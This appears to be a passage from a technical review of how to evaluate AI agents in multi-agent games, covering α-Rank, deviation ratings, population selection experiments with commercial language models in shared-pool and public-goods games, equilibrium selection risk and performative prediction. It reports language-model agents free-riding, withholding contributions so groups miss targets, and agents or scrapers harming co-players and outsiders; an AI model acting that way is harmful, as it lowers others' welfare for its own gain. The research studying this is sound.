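| 1 | 19% | 67% | 14% |
| 10 | 32% | 37% | 32% |
| 50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

At α = 1, paper lasts longest because scissors gains so little from beating it that most scissors newcomers die out. At α = 50, even this small gain makes a takeover by scissors almost certain, so the population spends equal time on rock, paper and scissors.

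Because α matters so much, Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising it until the ranking stops changing. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) describes an alternative that makes α infinite and adds a small chance of moving along any link, so the process cannot get stuck. Both methods produce a three-way tie for this game. An evaluator who believes people respond only moderately to payoffs would instead rank paper first.

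α-Rank can handle many policies at once. Omidshafiei and colleagues used it to rank 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, saved at different stages of training. The last version came first, with 39 percent of the long-run weight, but a version from 86 percent of the way through training came fifth, ahead of several later ones. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (Koliou and Vouros, 2025) uses α-Rank to compare combinations of playing styles in a task where agents have to colour a network together.

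### The dispute over computing cost

Omidshafiei and colleagues describe α-Rank as tractable because its running time grows with at most the cube of the number of policy combinations. Computing a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, is believed to be intractable in general. Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2019) object in *α^α-Rank* that the number of combinations itself grows exponentially with the number of players, since N players with k policies each have k^N combinations.

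Yang and colleagues raised this with the developers of α-Rank, who replied that the method takes the complete payoff table as its input. It is correct to describe the running time relative to either the size of the table or the number of players, but the number of players is more useful to someone who still has to build the table.

Yang and colleagues estimate that for about 20 players with eight policies each, calculating the transition probabilities alone would cost about a trillion dollars. This appears to be a mistake, because their own operation count and hardware price give roughly $72,000. But the evaluator would still have to simulate more than a quintillion combinations of policies and store over a hundred transition probabilities for each.

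The problem is much smaller when the players are interchangeable and meet in pairs. The AlphaZero ranking needed 56 points on the graph, one for each version. For games with more roles, Yang and colleagues propose an approximation that samples the combinations and adds policies gradually. They ran it on a problem with about 33 million combinations, although in the worst case it needs no less computation than α-Rank.

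### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu et al., 2025) extended protection against duplicates to games with any number of players and any payoffs. The method uses an imaginary mediator who randomly picks a combination of policies and tells each player which one to use, much like a traffic light directing drivers. The mediator's plan is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player could earn more on average by ignoring the instructions and always using the same policy.

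A policy's deviation rating is the average gain from ignoring the mediator and always using that policy. In equilibrium this gain is never above zero, so the best possible rating is zero. The ratings come from a repeated calculation:

1. Find the plan that makes the largest gain from deviating as small as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the policies that reach this largest gain.
3. Repeat for the remaining policies, keeping the fixed ratings as they are.

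Several plans may solve the problem, but they all give the same ratings, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose between equilibria. Each round is also a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the mediator recommends tit-for-tat to both players with probability 1/17 and constant defection with probability 16/17. A player who always uses tit-for-tat scores 1 point less than by following the recommendation when the mediator recommends defection, an average loss of 16/17 of a point. A player who always defects scores 16 points less when the mediator recommends tit-for-tat, which is also an average loss of 16/17. Both policies therefore score about −0.94.

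Marris and colleagues applied the method to language models using August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. In their three-player game, two players each choose a model and the third chooses a task. Each model player earns its model's score on the task minus the other model's score. The task player earns the size of that difference, so it prefers tasks on which the two models' scores are far apart.

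Plain averages and Elo ranked the models almost identically. Deviation ratings instead produced a four-way tie for first place between GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each had its own strength, such as code generation for Claude and summarising for Gemini. No single model was best at everything, so ranking the four in a strict order would have required deciding which tasks matter more.

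Marris and colleagues also tested whether deviation ratings help developers choose which policies to keep. They started with eight random policies per player, then repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. Both deviation ratings and plain averages moved the surviving policies closer to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings did so in a game that was not zero-sum. Average payoffs did not rise under either method, even when the policies became harder to exploit.

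### Sampling error and missing policies

All these methods treat the numbers in the table as exact, but simulations only estimate them. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, prove that if every payoff in the table is within ε of its true value, then in an equilibrium of the table, no player can increase their true payoff by more than 2ε by switching to another policy in the table.

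The factor of two arises because both estimated payoffs may be wrong. Switching policies gains nothing in the table, but the alternative may earn up to ε more than its estimate and the current policy up to ε less, so the true gain could be as much as 2ε.

Suppose that everyone in the auction offers 30 percent, and that a bidder who switches to 40 percent is estimated to earn about 1 point less. The true gain from switching can't be positive if every estimate is accurate to within 0.4 points, but it could be if the estimates may be off by 0.6. Halving the error generally takes four times as many simulations, and the guarantee requires every payoff in the table to be accurate, so large tables take many simulations to estimate well.

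Filling gaps by interpolation can cause larger errors. Wellman and colleagues show that averaging the payoffs for the 30 and 50 percent bidders gives an estimate of 47.9 for the 40 percent bidder, while simulation gives 50.5. This 2.6-point error is more than twice what a bidder actually loses by switching from 30 to 40 percent.

The 2ε limit also doesn't mean that the table's equilibrium is close to a true one, because players may have little to gain by leaving a combination of policies that is very different from any exact equilibrium. The ranking can be wrong too, especially with Nash averaging, where a small change in one payoff can break a tie.

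Missing policies are a more serious problem, because the limit does not cover them. In the game with policies A, B and C, suppose the evaluator stops after adding C. The table then has an equilibrium in which both players use C, with zero regret and no sampling error. But in the full game, a player who switches to B gains 2 points.

A mix of about 41 percent A and 59 percent C would be safer, even though it is not an equilibrium of the smaller table. An opponent in the full game could gain at most 1.22 points against it. Wang and colleagues recommend using the lowest such figure to judge how well a set of policies covers a game. Calculating it requires knowing the best responses in the full game, which often takes too much computation. Some researchers instead test only against policies that their own search methods have produced, but Wang and colleagues found that this can make highly exploitable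 policies look safe.

### What each method assumes about the other agents

The methods rank policies differently mainly because they make different assumptions about how the other agents choose theirs. For tit-for-tat and the constant defector in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the results are:

| Method | How the other agents choose | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Every policy in the table is equally common | Tit-for-tat (19.5 to 12) |
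| Elo | As in the recorded matches, with only wins counted | Constant defector |
| Loss against equilibrium | Everyone plays one chosen equilibrium | Depends on the equilibrium |
| α-Rank, one population | They copy the winner of a match between the two policies | Constant defector |
| α-Rank, two populations | They copy whoever does better in the same role | Tit-for-tat |
| Deviation ratings | They follow a mediator's plan | Tie |

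The two versions of α-Rank give different rankings because they compare different payoffs. With one population, the method compares the defector's 14 points with the 9 that tit-for-tat earns in the same match, and leaves out what each policy earns against its own kind. With two populations, a defector who enters a role filled by tit-for-tat players earns 14 points while the others in that role earn 30. A tit-for-tat player who enters a role filled by defectors earns only 1 point less than they do. Tit-for-tat is therefore much harder to displace, so it receives nearly all the weight when selection is strong but finite. With infinite α, the size of the loss no longer matters and the two policies tie.

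The two-population model fits a market where buyers copy other buyers and sellers copy other sellers. Neither version fits well if all agents belong to one population and meet at random, because a policy's success then depends partly on how it does against itself. The Moran process in the previous section includes those payoffs, and it strongly favoured tit-for-tat over constant defection.

It is reasonable to assume equilibrium opponents when the opponents are professional traders who study their rivals and quickly correct their mistakes. The assumption works poorly in a market full of customers who rarely change their settings, because a policy can keep profiting from weak opponents for years. If the evaluator knows roughly how common each policy is, an average weighted by those shares is a better estimate of what a newcomer will earn at first.

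## Does the policy that spreads also benefit the group?

A policy can pass an invasion test or top a ranking and still lower everyone's payoff, as the late defector did in the first section. To detect this, an evaluator needs a separate measure of *group welfare*, usually the sum of all players' payoffs. Some evaluators use the payoff of the worst-off player instead.

### A shared pool with a target

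Huynh and colleagues measured selection and welfare in the shared-pool game from the first section, where six players may lose what they have kept if the pool misses its target. Each player starts with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. The target is 120 units, so an equal split is 20 per player, or 2 per round.

Whether the target is worth reaching depends on the risk of catastrophe. A group that splits the cost equally keeps 20 units per player. A group that pays nothing keeps an average of 36 per player when the risk is 10 percent, but only 4 when it is 90 percent. The two options are equal at 50 percent. Everyone paying nothing is a Nash equilibrium even at high risk, because one player can't reach the target alone.

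The researchers ran 3,950 games with five commercial models. In self-play, each model played at 11 levels of risk, from 0 to 100 percent:

| Model | Games reaching the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 |

The best possible average was 25.5. Gemini and Grok both reached the target every time, but Gemini kept four times as much because Grok continued contributing after the pool was full. Qwen3 usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups just missed the target.

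Every model except Grok contributed about the same amount at every risk above zero, even though Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly when the researchers asked them separately which option paid more. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules reached the target in half their games at 90 percent risk and in none at 10 percent.

### Scripted partners and mixed groups

In another 1,000 games, each model played with five scripted partners. The researchers found the best response by checking every possible sequence of the model's ten moves. The models played optimally in only 186 games, and the best response in all of them was to pay the equal share.

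When a model has no indication that its partners are scripted, contributing in the early rounds may be reasonable. Contributions after the outcome is certain are therefore clearer evidence of a mistake. With partners that never contributed, Qwen3 and Grok each contributed more than 11 units after the target became unreachable. The other three models almost completely stopped contributing.

Some groups also mixed two models, in every combination of seats. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen3 agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Gemini contributes exactly its share, so one missed contribution is enough to make the group fail. Claude tends to contribute slightly more than its share, and groups of five Claude agents and one Qwen3 agent reached the target in all 30 games.

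Yet the player who pays least has the highest expected payoff in its group. Everyone faces the same pool and the same catastrophe, so two players' payoffs differ only by what each has kept. Suppose one player pays 18 units and another pays 20. If the group reaches the target, the first finishes 2 units ahead. If the group misses the target and the risk of catastrophe is 90 percent, the first is still 0.2 units ahead on average, even if the 2 units it withheld caused the failure.

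A newcomer can therefore do better than the rest of its group while making everyone worse off, or do worse than the rest while making everyone better off. The payoffs at 90 percent risk include examples of both:

| One newcomer among five residents | Newcomer's payoff | Each resident's payoff beside it | Each resident's payoff without it | Group total with newcomer | Group total without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
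| Qwen3 among Gemini | 9.5 | 9.2 | 20.0 | 55 | 120 |
| Gemini among GPT | 19.8 | 19.9 | 16.4 | 119 | 98 |
| Grok among Qwen3 | 8.8 | 13.5 | 2.2 | 76 | 13 |

Qwen3 outscores the Gemini agents by 0.1 units but cuts the group's total by more than half. Grok raises the total for a Qwen3 group almost sixfold and earns four times what a Qwen3 agent earns in self-play, but it finishes well behind the other players. Each result for a mixed group comes from only ten games, so Qwen3's small lead over Gemini may be due to chance.

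### Selection in small and large populations

The size of the population determines which of these comparisons matters for selection. If the population has only six agents, they all play in the same group and can only copy each other. A lone Qwen3 agent among five Gemini agents then has a 26 percent chance of taking over, compared with 17 percent if selection favored neither type.

Adding a seventh agent is enough to remove Qwen3's initial advantage. If groups of six form at random, each Gemini agent has a one in six chance of playing without the Qwen3 agent, and earns 20 when it does. Its average payoff is then:

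(5/6 × 9.16) + (1/6 × 20) = 10.97

This is more than Qwen3's 9.52. In a population of 30, a Gemini agent averages 18.1, and Qwen3's chance of taking over is practically zero.

Huynh and colleagues extended this comparison to all five models, using imitation by pairwise comparison and the rare-newcomer method from the section on population size. In the long run, the results were:

| Risk | Population | Most common model (share of time) | Groups reaching the target | Average payoff | Average payoff if all models were equally common |
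|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | Qwen3 (89%) | 9% | 19.5 | 17.0 |
| 10% | 30 | Qwen3 (100%) | 0% | 19.5 | 17.0 |
| 50% | 6 | Qwen3 (66%) | 28% | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| 50% | 30 | Gemini (100%) | 100% | 20.0 | 14.6 |
| 90% | 6 | Qwen3 (47%) | 47% | 10.6 | 12.0 |
| 90% | 30 | Gemini (100%) | 100% | 20.0 | 12.0 |

At 90 percent risk, the success rate in a population of six was 47 percent after selection, compared with 76 percent for a model picked at random. The most common model changed from Qwen3 to Gemini once the population reached seven agents at 90 percent risk, or eight at 50 percent risk.

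The success rate is a poor measure of welfare when the risk is low. At 10 percent risk, selection made agents almost never reach the target but raised their average payoff from 17.0 to 19.5, because the target wasn't worth the contributions it required. Even so, the selected agents earned far less than the 36 units they could have averaged by contributing nothing.

Which model wins is less certain than the rule that the smallest contributor earns most, which follows from the payoffs. Whether Qwen3 skipped the last payment depended on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers removed two hints about splitting the cost equally, Qwen3 agents contributed nearly 35 units each in self-play and reached the target. The selection results use only the original prompt. Under weak selection, GPT narrowly led in the population of six at 50 and 90 percent risk, and it also led there when the researchers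 removed Qwen3.

Huynh and colleagues also caution that they tested one game in English, with one model per company and ten games per condition. The prompt did not show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of the wasted payments. In mixed groups, each model's agents sat in adjacent seats, which could have affected the results.

### When harming others pays

The same effect appears in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In a population of one defector and one tit-for-tat player, the defector scores 14 points and the tit-for-tat player scores 9. If a second tit-for-tat player is added, each tit-for-tat player earns 30 points against the other and 9 against the defector, for an average of 19.5 per match, while the defector still averages 14.

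In a population of N agents who all play each other, a resident meets a lone newcomer in one of its N − 1 matches. Harming residents therefore improves the newcomer's relative position much more in a small population. Biologists use the word *spite* for a willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model by Morgan and Steiglitz in which selection acts on an adjusted payoff:

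adjusted payoff = own payoff − s × co-player's payoff

Here s is the degree of spite, from 0 to 1. In the ten-round game, the adjustment changes the share that tit-for-tat needs to spread among defectors from 1/17 to (1 + 4s)/(17 − 17s). At s = 0.5, tit-for-tat needs 35 percent, and above about s = 0.76 it can't spread whatever its starting share.

*Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) argues that evolution in small populations need not lead to a Nash equilibrium. Its model produces spite in the ultimatum game, where one player offers to share a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. A second player who rejects a small offer loses a little, while the first player loses much more. Spite is a concern in markets with few competitors, where a company may benefit from driving out a rival even if it loses money doing so.

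### Imitation among 512 users

Willis and colleagues, in their study of hundreds of agents, kept the population at 512 and changed the size of the groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write coded strategies with either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games:

- **Public goods:** each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally.
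- **Collective risk:** each player keeps one unit or gives it up. If at least half give it up, everyone receives two units.
- **Common resource:** each player harvests from a shared stock, either with restraint or at twice that rate. The stock grows back unless the players exhaust it.

Games lasted 20 rounds, and players could see how many others had cooperated but not who. Welfare was the group's total earnings, scaled so that 0 percent was the lowest possible total and 100 percent the highest.

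The first tests put strategies from the same model together in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In the public goods game, Gemini's strategies did fairly well even when all of them were selfish, while GPT's earned almost the minimum when most were selfish. In the common resource game, Gemini's strategies did well in every group of four, but in groups of 64, even a group made up entirely of collective strategies reached only about 50 percent.

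The researchers then simulated 512 users who could copy each other's choice of model and attitude. In each generation, users played four games in random groups, then imitated each other by pairwise comparison. Occasionally a user switched model or attitude at random. After 2,000 generations, the averages over 100 runs were:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
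|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The 23 percent in the collective risk game is no better than the 24 percent that 64 players would score if they all kept their units. Contributing nothing scores above zero because the lowest possible total occurs when a group falls one contributor short of the threshold.

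Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them happen to consist entirely of collective users, who then earn enough for others to copy them. But a player also loses less by cooperating in a small group. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four, but only about 3 percent in a group of 64. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

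These results are compatible with Huynh and colleagues' finding that selection can work better in a larger population, because the two studies enlarged the population differently. Huynh and colleagues added more six-player groups, so agents could compare themselves with players whom the newcomer had not harmed. Willis and colleagues made each group larger, which spread each selfish user's harm over more people.

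The share of collective users was also an unreliable guide to welfare. In the common resource game with groups of four, making users four times as sensitive to payoffs cut the collective share from 56 to 12 percent, yet welfare rose from 91 to 94 percent. Most users had switched to Gemini's selfish strategies, which managed the resource well in small groups. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) gives another reason not to judge welfare by the level of cooperation. Rewards and punishments can make people cooperate more, but they also use up resources, so total welfare can fall.

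### What imitation by payoff leaves out

Real users do not choose an assistant only for the payoff it earns them. Willis and colleagues note that their model ignores brand loyalty, the cost of switching and any preference unrelated to payoff. Loyal users could slow the spread of a selfish assistant, but they could also keep a harmful one in use after a better one arrived. The simulated agents also could not communicate or build reputations. Willis and colleagues therefore present their results as a sign of possible risks, not as a forecast.

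The payoff may also leave out effects on people outside the game. In the simulated market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged only for the length of the output, selection cut the average length from 309 to 160 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models produce). Agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes, which caused the fall in accuracy described in the first section. The surviving agents were more profitable, but a customer who needed correct answers would have been much worse off.

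### Equilibrium selection risk

A group can have several stable states, and a new system may move it from one to another. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi and colleagues define *equilibrium selection risk* as the welfare lost in such a move:

risk = welfare in the old equilibrium − welfare in the new equilibrium

In the shared-pool game at 90 percent risk, an equal split and universal refusal to pay are both equilibria. Each player keeps 20 units under the equal split and an average of 4 when everyone refuses. A deployment that moved a group from the equal split to universal refusal would therefore have an equilibrium selection risk of 16 units per player, or 96 for the group.

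The result depends on how the evaluator measures welfare. Suppose instead that three players pay 34 units each, one pays 18 and two pay nothing. The group still reaches the target exactly, and nobody can gain by paying less, so this is also an equilibrium. The total the players keep is unchanged, so the risk is zero if the evaluator measures welfare by that total. If the evaluator looks at the worst-off player, who now keeps 6 units instead of 20, the risk is 14.

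The scale of a release also matters. Each equilibrium has a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which the group will move towards it. For tit-for-tat and constant defection, the border between the two basins is the threshold share of 1/17. A small trial may therefore leave the group at the same equilibrium while a full release moves it to another. Trivedi and colleagues add that network effects, infrastructure and habit can make such a move hard to reverse.

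The definition covers only moves between equilibria, but a group can also do badly without settling into an equilibrium. At 90 percent risk, groups of Qwen3 agents averaged 2.2 units per player because they contributed almost enough to reach the target but missed it. They would have averaged 4 units by contributing nothing.

### Would competition favour cooperative systems?

Some people argue that selection will solve these problems without special effort, because users will abandon AI systems that fail to cooperate, regulators will reject them, or more cooperative rivals will replace them. Trivedi and colleagues accept that selection can produce cooperation, but only if agents meet repeatedly and can identify each other. Others must also be able to punish bad behaviour or damage the offender's reputation, and selection must act before too much harm has accumulated.

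They argue that AI systems often fail to meet these conditions. Many interactions are anonymous or pass through intermediaries, and a company can retrain a system or deploy it under another name. Much of the harm may also fall on third parties. Willis and colleagues give the example of automated programs that collected training data so aggressively that they knocked some small code-hosting websites offline. The operators get the data, while the websites and their users suffer the disruption. Competition may also fail to protect customers from pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high.

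The experimental evidence is mixed. *The Energy Society* (2026) cites work by Tonini and Galke in which competition between groups helped language-model agents cooperate. It also cites a debate study in which the threat of elimination made agents overly competitive and worse at the task. Trivedi and colleagues point out that Tonini and Galke used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with identifiable partners and fixed rules, so the conditions for cooperation were already in place.

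Even if people reward good behaviour, they may not reward the right systems. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that spread by attracting resources, where acting in people's interests slows a system's spread. If all systems share the benefits of good behaviour, the well-behaved ones gain no advantage, so people must direct their support to those systems specifically. If they do this too inaccurately, selection in the model favours no good behaviour at all.

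*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) is more hopeful about markets, provided that they have effective rules and reputation systems. Like Trivedi and colleagues, it makes cooperation depend on the surrounding institutions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) leaves open how competition affects which agents companies build. It notes that one type of agent might work best with its own kind, while another does best by exploiting the first type. In that case, the outcome would depend partly on which type was already common.

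### What to report beside the newcomer's payoff

An evaluator should report what the co-players earned with the newcomer and what they earned without it. The Qwen3 agent earned slightly more than the other players, 9.5 units to their 9.2, but each player had earned 20 units before. The group's total and its lowest individual payoff would also show whether the newcomer's gain left another player worse off.

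Huynh and colleagues recommend comparing the group's payoff with the best it could have achieved, and reporting contributions that could no longer affect the outcome. These figures would have distinguished Gemini from Grok, since both had perfect success rates. If customers or other outsiders depend on the agents' work, the evaluator needs a separate measure of what those outsiders receive, such as the accuracy of the answers in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets.

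The evaluator should also state the size of each group and of the whole population, and repeat the test at other plausible sizes. A company that tests its agent in a single group of six may find that it beats every other agent there, even though it would quickly disappear from a population of 30.

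## What changes when the other agents adapt to the newcomer?

Most of the tests described so far keep the other agents' policies fixed, even when the share of agents using each policy changes. After the newcomer is deployed, other agents may change their policies in response. For example, when a search engine changes how it ranks pages, people who want their sites to rank highly work out what changed and rewrite their pages, as Trivedi and colleagues describe in their paper on "solipsistic" AI design. The engine then has to rank different pages from the ones its developers tested it on.

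A policy can score well in a test and badly a few months later without changing, because the other agents have adapted to it. In some games its score rises instead, as the others learn to work with it.

### Static and dynamic evaluation

Trivedi and colleagues divide an evaluation into a distribution of test interactions and a rule for scoring the policy's behaviour in them. The evaluation is *static* if the distribution is the same for every policy tested. It is *dynamic* if the distribution depends on the tested policy, because the co-players update their own policies in response to its behaviour. Adding more tasks or opponents to a static test doesn't make it dynamic.

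Some tests involve change but are still static by this definition. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) describes a competition in which an AI agent can revise its game-playing program after seeing its results. The agent gets up to 16 evaluations against the full pool of opponents and keeps its best rating, but the opponents' ratings stay fixed. *Epistemic Social Learning* (Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) tested learning agents against opponents that switched to a different type of behaviour every 200 rounds, and at random times in between, regardless of what the learner did.

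"Dynamic evaluation" also has another meaning in research on AI agents. *DynSTEER* (2026), for example, uses it for methods that select or alter test tasks during the evaluation.

A co-player that turns against a defector after 20 rounds may have learned to do so, or it may be following a fixed rule with a delay. This distinction matters less to the evaluator than whether the test lasts long enough for the change to happen.

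### Historical and deployed scores

Trivedi and colleagues compare two scores for the same policy. The historical score is its expected payoff if the others behave as they did in past data. The deployed score is its expected payoff once they have responded to it. The difference is:

gap = historical score − deployed score

Suppose a company's buying agent deals with 100 sellers. Each deal creates a gain of 1, and the agent demands a share d of it. Every seller in the past data accepts, so the historical score is 100d. After deployment, a seller leaves if it can get more than 1 − d elsewhere. If the sellers' outside offers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then 100(1 − d) of them stay, and the deployed score is 100d(1 − d).

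| Share demanded | Historical score | Deployed score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 70% | 70 | 21 | 49 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A developer who looked only at the historical score would choose the agent that demands everything, and that agent would soon have no sellers. The agents that demand 30 and 70 percent earn the same after deployment, although the second has more than twice the historical score of the first.

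### When a better historical score makes deployment worse

Trivedi and colleagues call a policy *self-undermining* if the small change that most improves its historical score would lower its deployed score. Their argument uses the chain rule from calculus to split the effect of a small change into two parts:

change in deployed score = direct effect, with the others' policies held fixed + effect of the others' responses

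For the buying agent, the two parts are:

100(1 − d) − 100d

The first part is the extra money from the sellers who stay, and the second is the money lost from those who leave. When the agent demands 30 percent, the parts are 70 and −30, so it would earn more by demanding slightly more. At 70 percent they are 30 and −70, so it would earn less by demanding more, even though the historical score keeps rising. The agent is self-undermining only when it demands more than half.

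The general argument has four conditions:

1. The others choose best responses to the policy.
2. Their responses change smoothly as the policy changes.
3. If the others' policies stayed fixed, a change that raised the historical score would also raise the deployed score.
4. The others' responses lower the newcomer's deployed score.

If the responses are also large enough, the second part outweighs the first and the deployed score falls. The evaluator can't tell from this argument how large the responses will be in any particular market, and so still has to measure them.

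The first two conditions are less restrictive than they look. Real agents rarely find an exact best response, and they may change their behaviour suddenly, but an inexact or sudden response can still hurt the newcomer.

The fourth condition is the most doubtful. It holds when one player's gain is the other's loss, because an opponent that responds better must leave the newcomer with less. But in many settings both sides benefit from adapting to each other. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) studied tasks in which two agents must settle on the same convention, such as where to meet, and some conventions give higher rewards than others. A partner that can change its convention helps the newcomer, because the newcomer can lead it to a better one.

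Some of Trivedi and colleagues' examples also do not establish the fourth condition. They cite evidence that habitual GPS users form weaker mental maps, and argue that these users then depend on the device more. This harms the users, but it doesn't necessarily make the device's directions worse. If the other agents' responses help the newcomer, the gap can even be negative, and a static test will underrate the policy.

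### Test length and adaptation time

Even when adaptation will eventually hurt a policy, a short test may end before it does. Suppose that residents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate unconditionally at first, but turn to permanent defection against a defector after 20 rounds. With Axelrod's payoffs, a newcomer that always defects earns 5 per round for the first 20 rounds and 1 per round after that. A reciprocator, such as tit-for-tat, earns 3 per round throughout. Their total payoffs are:

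| Rounds played | Defector | Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 60 |
| 30 | 110 | 90 |
| 40 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 180 | 300 |

An evaluator would prefer the defector after 30 rounds but the reciprocator after 100. If the residents take D rounds to respond, the defector's total after T rounds is 5D + (T − D), and the reciprocator's is 3T. These are equal when T = 2D, so the reciprocator leads only if the test lasts more than twice as long as the residents' delay. If the residents needed 200 rounds to respond, a 100-round test would end with the defector ahead by 500 to 300, before its payoff per round had dropped.

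The evaluator therefore has to choose the length of the test based on how long the other agents need to adapt. But a longer test isn't always more realistic. If the newcomer will meet each resident for only 30 rounds, and the residents don't warn each other, the defector really will earn more.

A single total also doesn't show when the newcomer earned its payoff. The evaluator should report separate scores for the newcomer's arrival, the adaptation period and the rounds afterwards. Suppose the residents switch at times spread evenly between rounds 10 and 30. The defector then averages 5 per round on arrival, about 3 during adaptation and 1 afterwards. Its average over 100 rounds is 1.8, which describes none of the three periods well. During adaptation it ties with the reciprocator, so a test that covered only those rounds would show no difference between them.

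Shukla and colleagues separately scored one such period, the 100 rounds after each switch by an opponent. They compared four learning methods on twelve small games, measuring how much less the learner earned than the best response to the opponent's new behaviour would have earned. The method that predicted the opponents' moves best had the largest shortfall, at 207.8 points, while the best-performing method had a shortfall of 163.0.

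They also found that a change in an opponent's behaviour often doesn't change the best response. Small shifts changed the best response in only 5 of 36 test conditions, medium shifts in 10 and large ones in 26. An evaluator who makes the co-players change only slightly may therefore learn little about how well a policy copes with adaptation.

### Performative prediction: the one-step version

Statisticians and computer scientists have studied a simpler form of the problem, in which a model's predictions affect what happens. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

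Let θ stand for the model's settings, and D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes that follows when the bank uses the model. The *performative risk* is the model's average error on the outcomes it helps to bring about:

PR(θ) = average error of model θ on outcomes drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower error on the outcomes that the current model produces. The bank has no reason to retrain a stable model, because training on the new data would return the same model. But the bank might still do better with a model that produced different outcomes.

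A coin-flip example from the paper shows the difference and applies equally well to loans. Suppose that 60 percent of one group of borrowers and 40 percent of another would default if predictions had no effect. Every 10 points that a prediction is above or below 50 percent raises or lowers the true default rate by 3 points.

If the bank predicts that 60 percent of the risky group will default, 63 percent do. It retrains and predicts 63 percent, and then 63.9 percent default. This continues until the prediction matches the outcome at about 64.3 percent, which is the stable model. The optimal model predicts 75 percent for the risky group, and 67.5 percent default. Its predictions are too extreme, but its average squared error is lower (0.225 versus 0.230) because it makes the outcomes easier to predict. The risky borrowers are worse off under the optimal model, since more of them default.

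Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the outcomes. Under similar conditions, every stable model is close to an optimal one. When these conditions don't hold, stable and optimal models can be very different, so *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) develops ways to search for the optimal model directly.

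The buying agent shows how bad a stable policy can be. For any given number of remaining sellers, the agent would earn more by demanding a larger share, so if its developer keeps retraining it on the latest data, it will end up demanding 100 percent and earning nothing. That is the only stable demand, even though the optimal demand of 50 percent would earn 25.

Trivedi and colleagues extend performative prediction to a series of decisions rather than a single prediction, and to several agents that each respond for their own reasons. The original framework assumes that the same model always produces the same outcomes, whenever someone deploys it. The residents who turn to permanent defection break this assumption. If they treat the company's next agent as the same player, they will defect from the start against a reciprocator that replaces the defector, although they would have cooperated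 with it if it had arrived first.

### Designing co-players that adapt

In a dynamic evaluation, the evaluator has to decide how the co-players will change. Trivedi and colleagues list several requirements for this and say that no existing method meets all of them.

The evaluator first has to decide what the co-players can learn. In one experiment, Mammadli and colleagues gave each side ten language models and a method for choosing which model would play the next round. The two sides then played 300 rounds of the two-firm production game. Each side's method updated its choices based on that side's own results, so each side faced an opponent that was responding to it.

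Thompson sampling, which picks each model with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far, did best of the seven methods. It scored 72.4 on a measure that combined payoff with the cost of running the models. Two variants designed for changing conditions, which ignore old results or give them less weight, scored 65.9 and 63.1. Mammadli and colleagues ran each pairing only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The co-players could choose only among ten fixed models, whereas a real competitor might retrain its model or write a new one.

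Co-players with a limited range can still reveal differences that fixed ones miss. Sriraman and colleagues tested their agent with partners that could follow only one convention and with partners that could follow several but not all. In a repeated matching game where each convention had a different value, the average scores were:

| Method | With fixed partners | With adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
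| ConventionPlay | 36.6 | 52.6 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 37.4 | 24.0 |
| Five-level reasoning | 37.2 | 25.7 |

ConventionPlay scores slightly lower than the other two methods with fixed partners, but about twice as high with adaptive ones. This is because it tries better conventions for three to six steps before adopting an inflexible partner's convention, while most other methods adopt it after one to three.

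The speed of adaptation matters as well as its range. Sriraman and colleagues also let partners adapt for a set number of steps, after which they repeated their last action for the rest of the game. ConventionPlay did slightly worse than the leading alternatives when partners had little time to adapt, but its advantage grew as they had more time. An evaluator who doesn't know how quickly real partners will adapt can vary the speed in this way and report the score at each speed.

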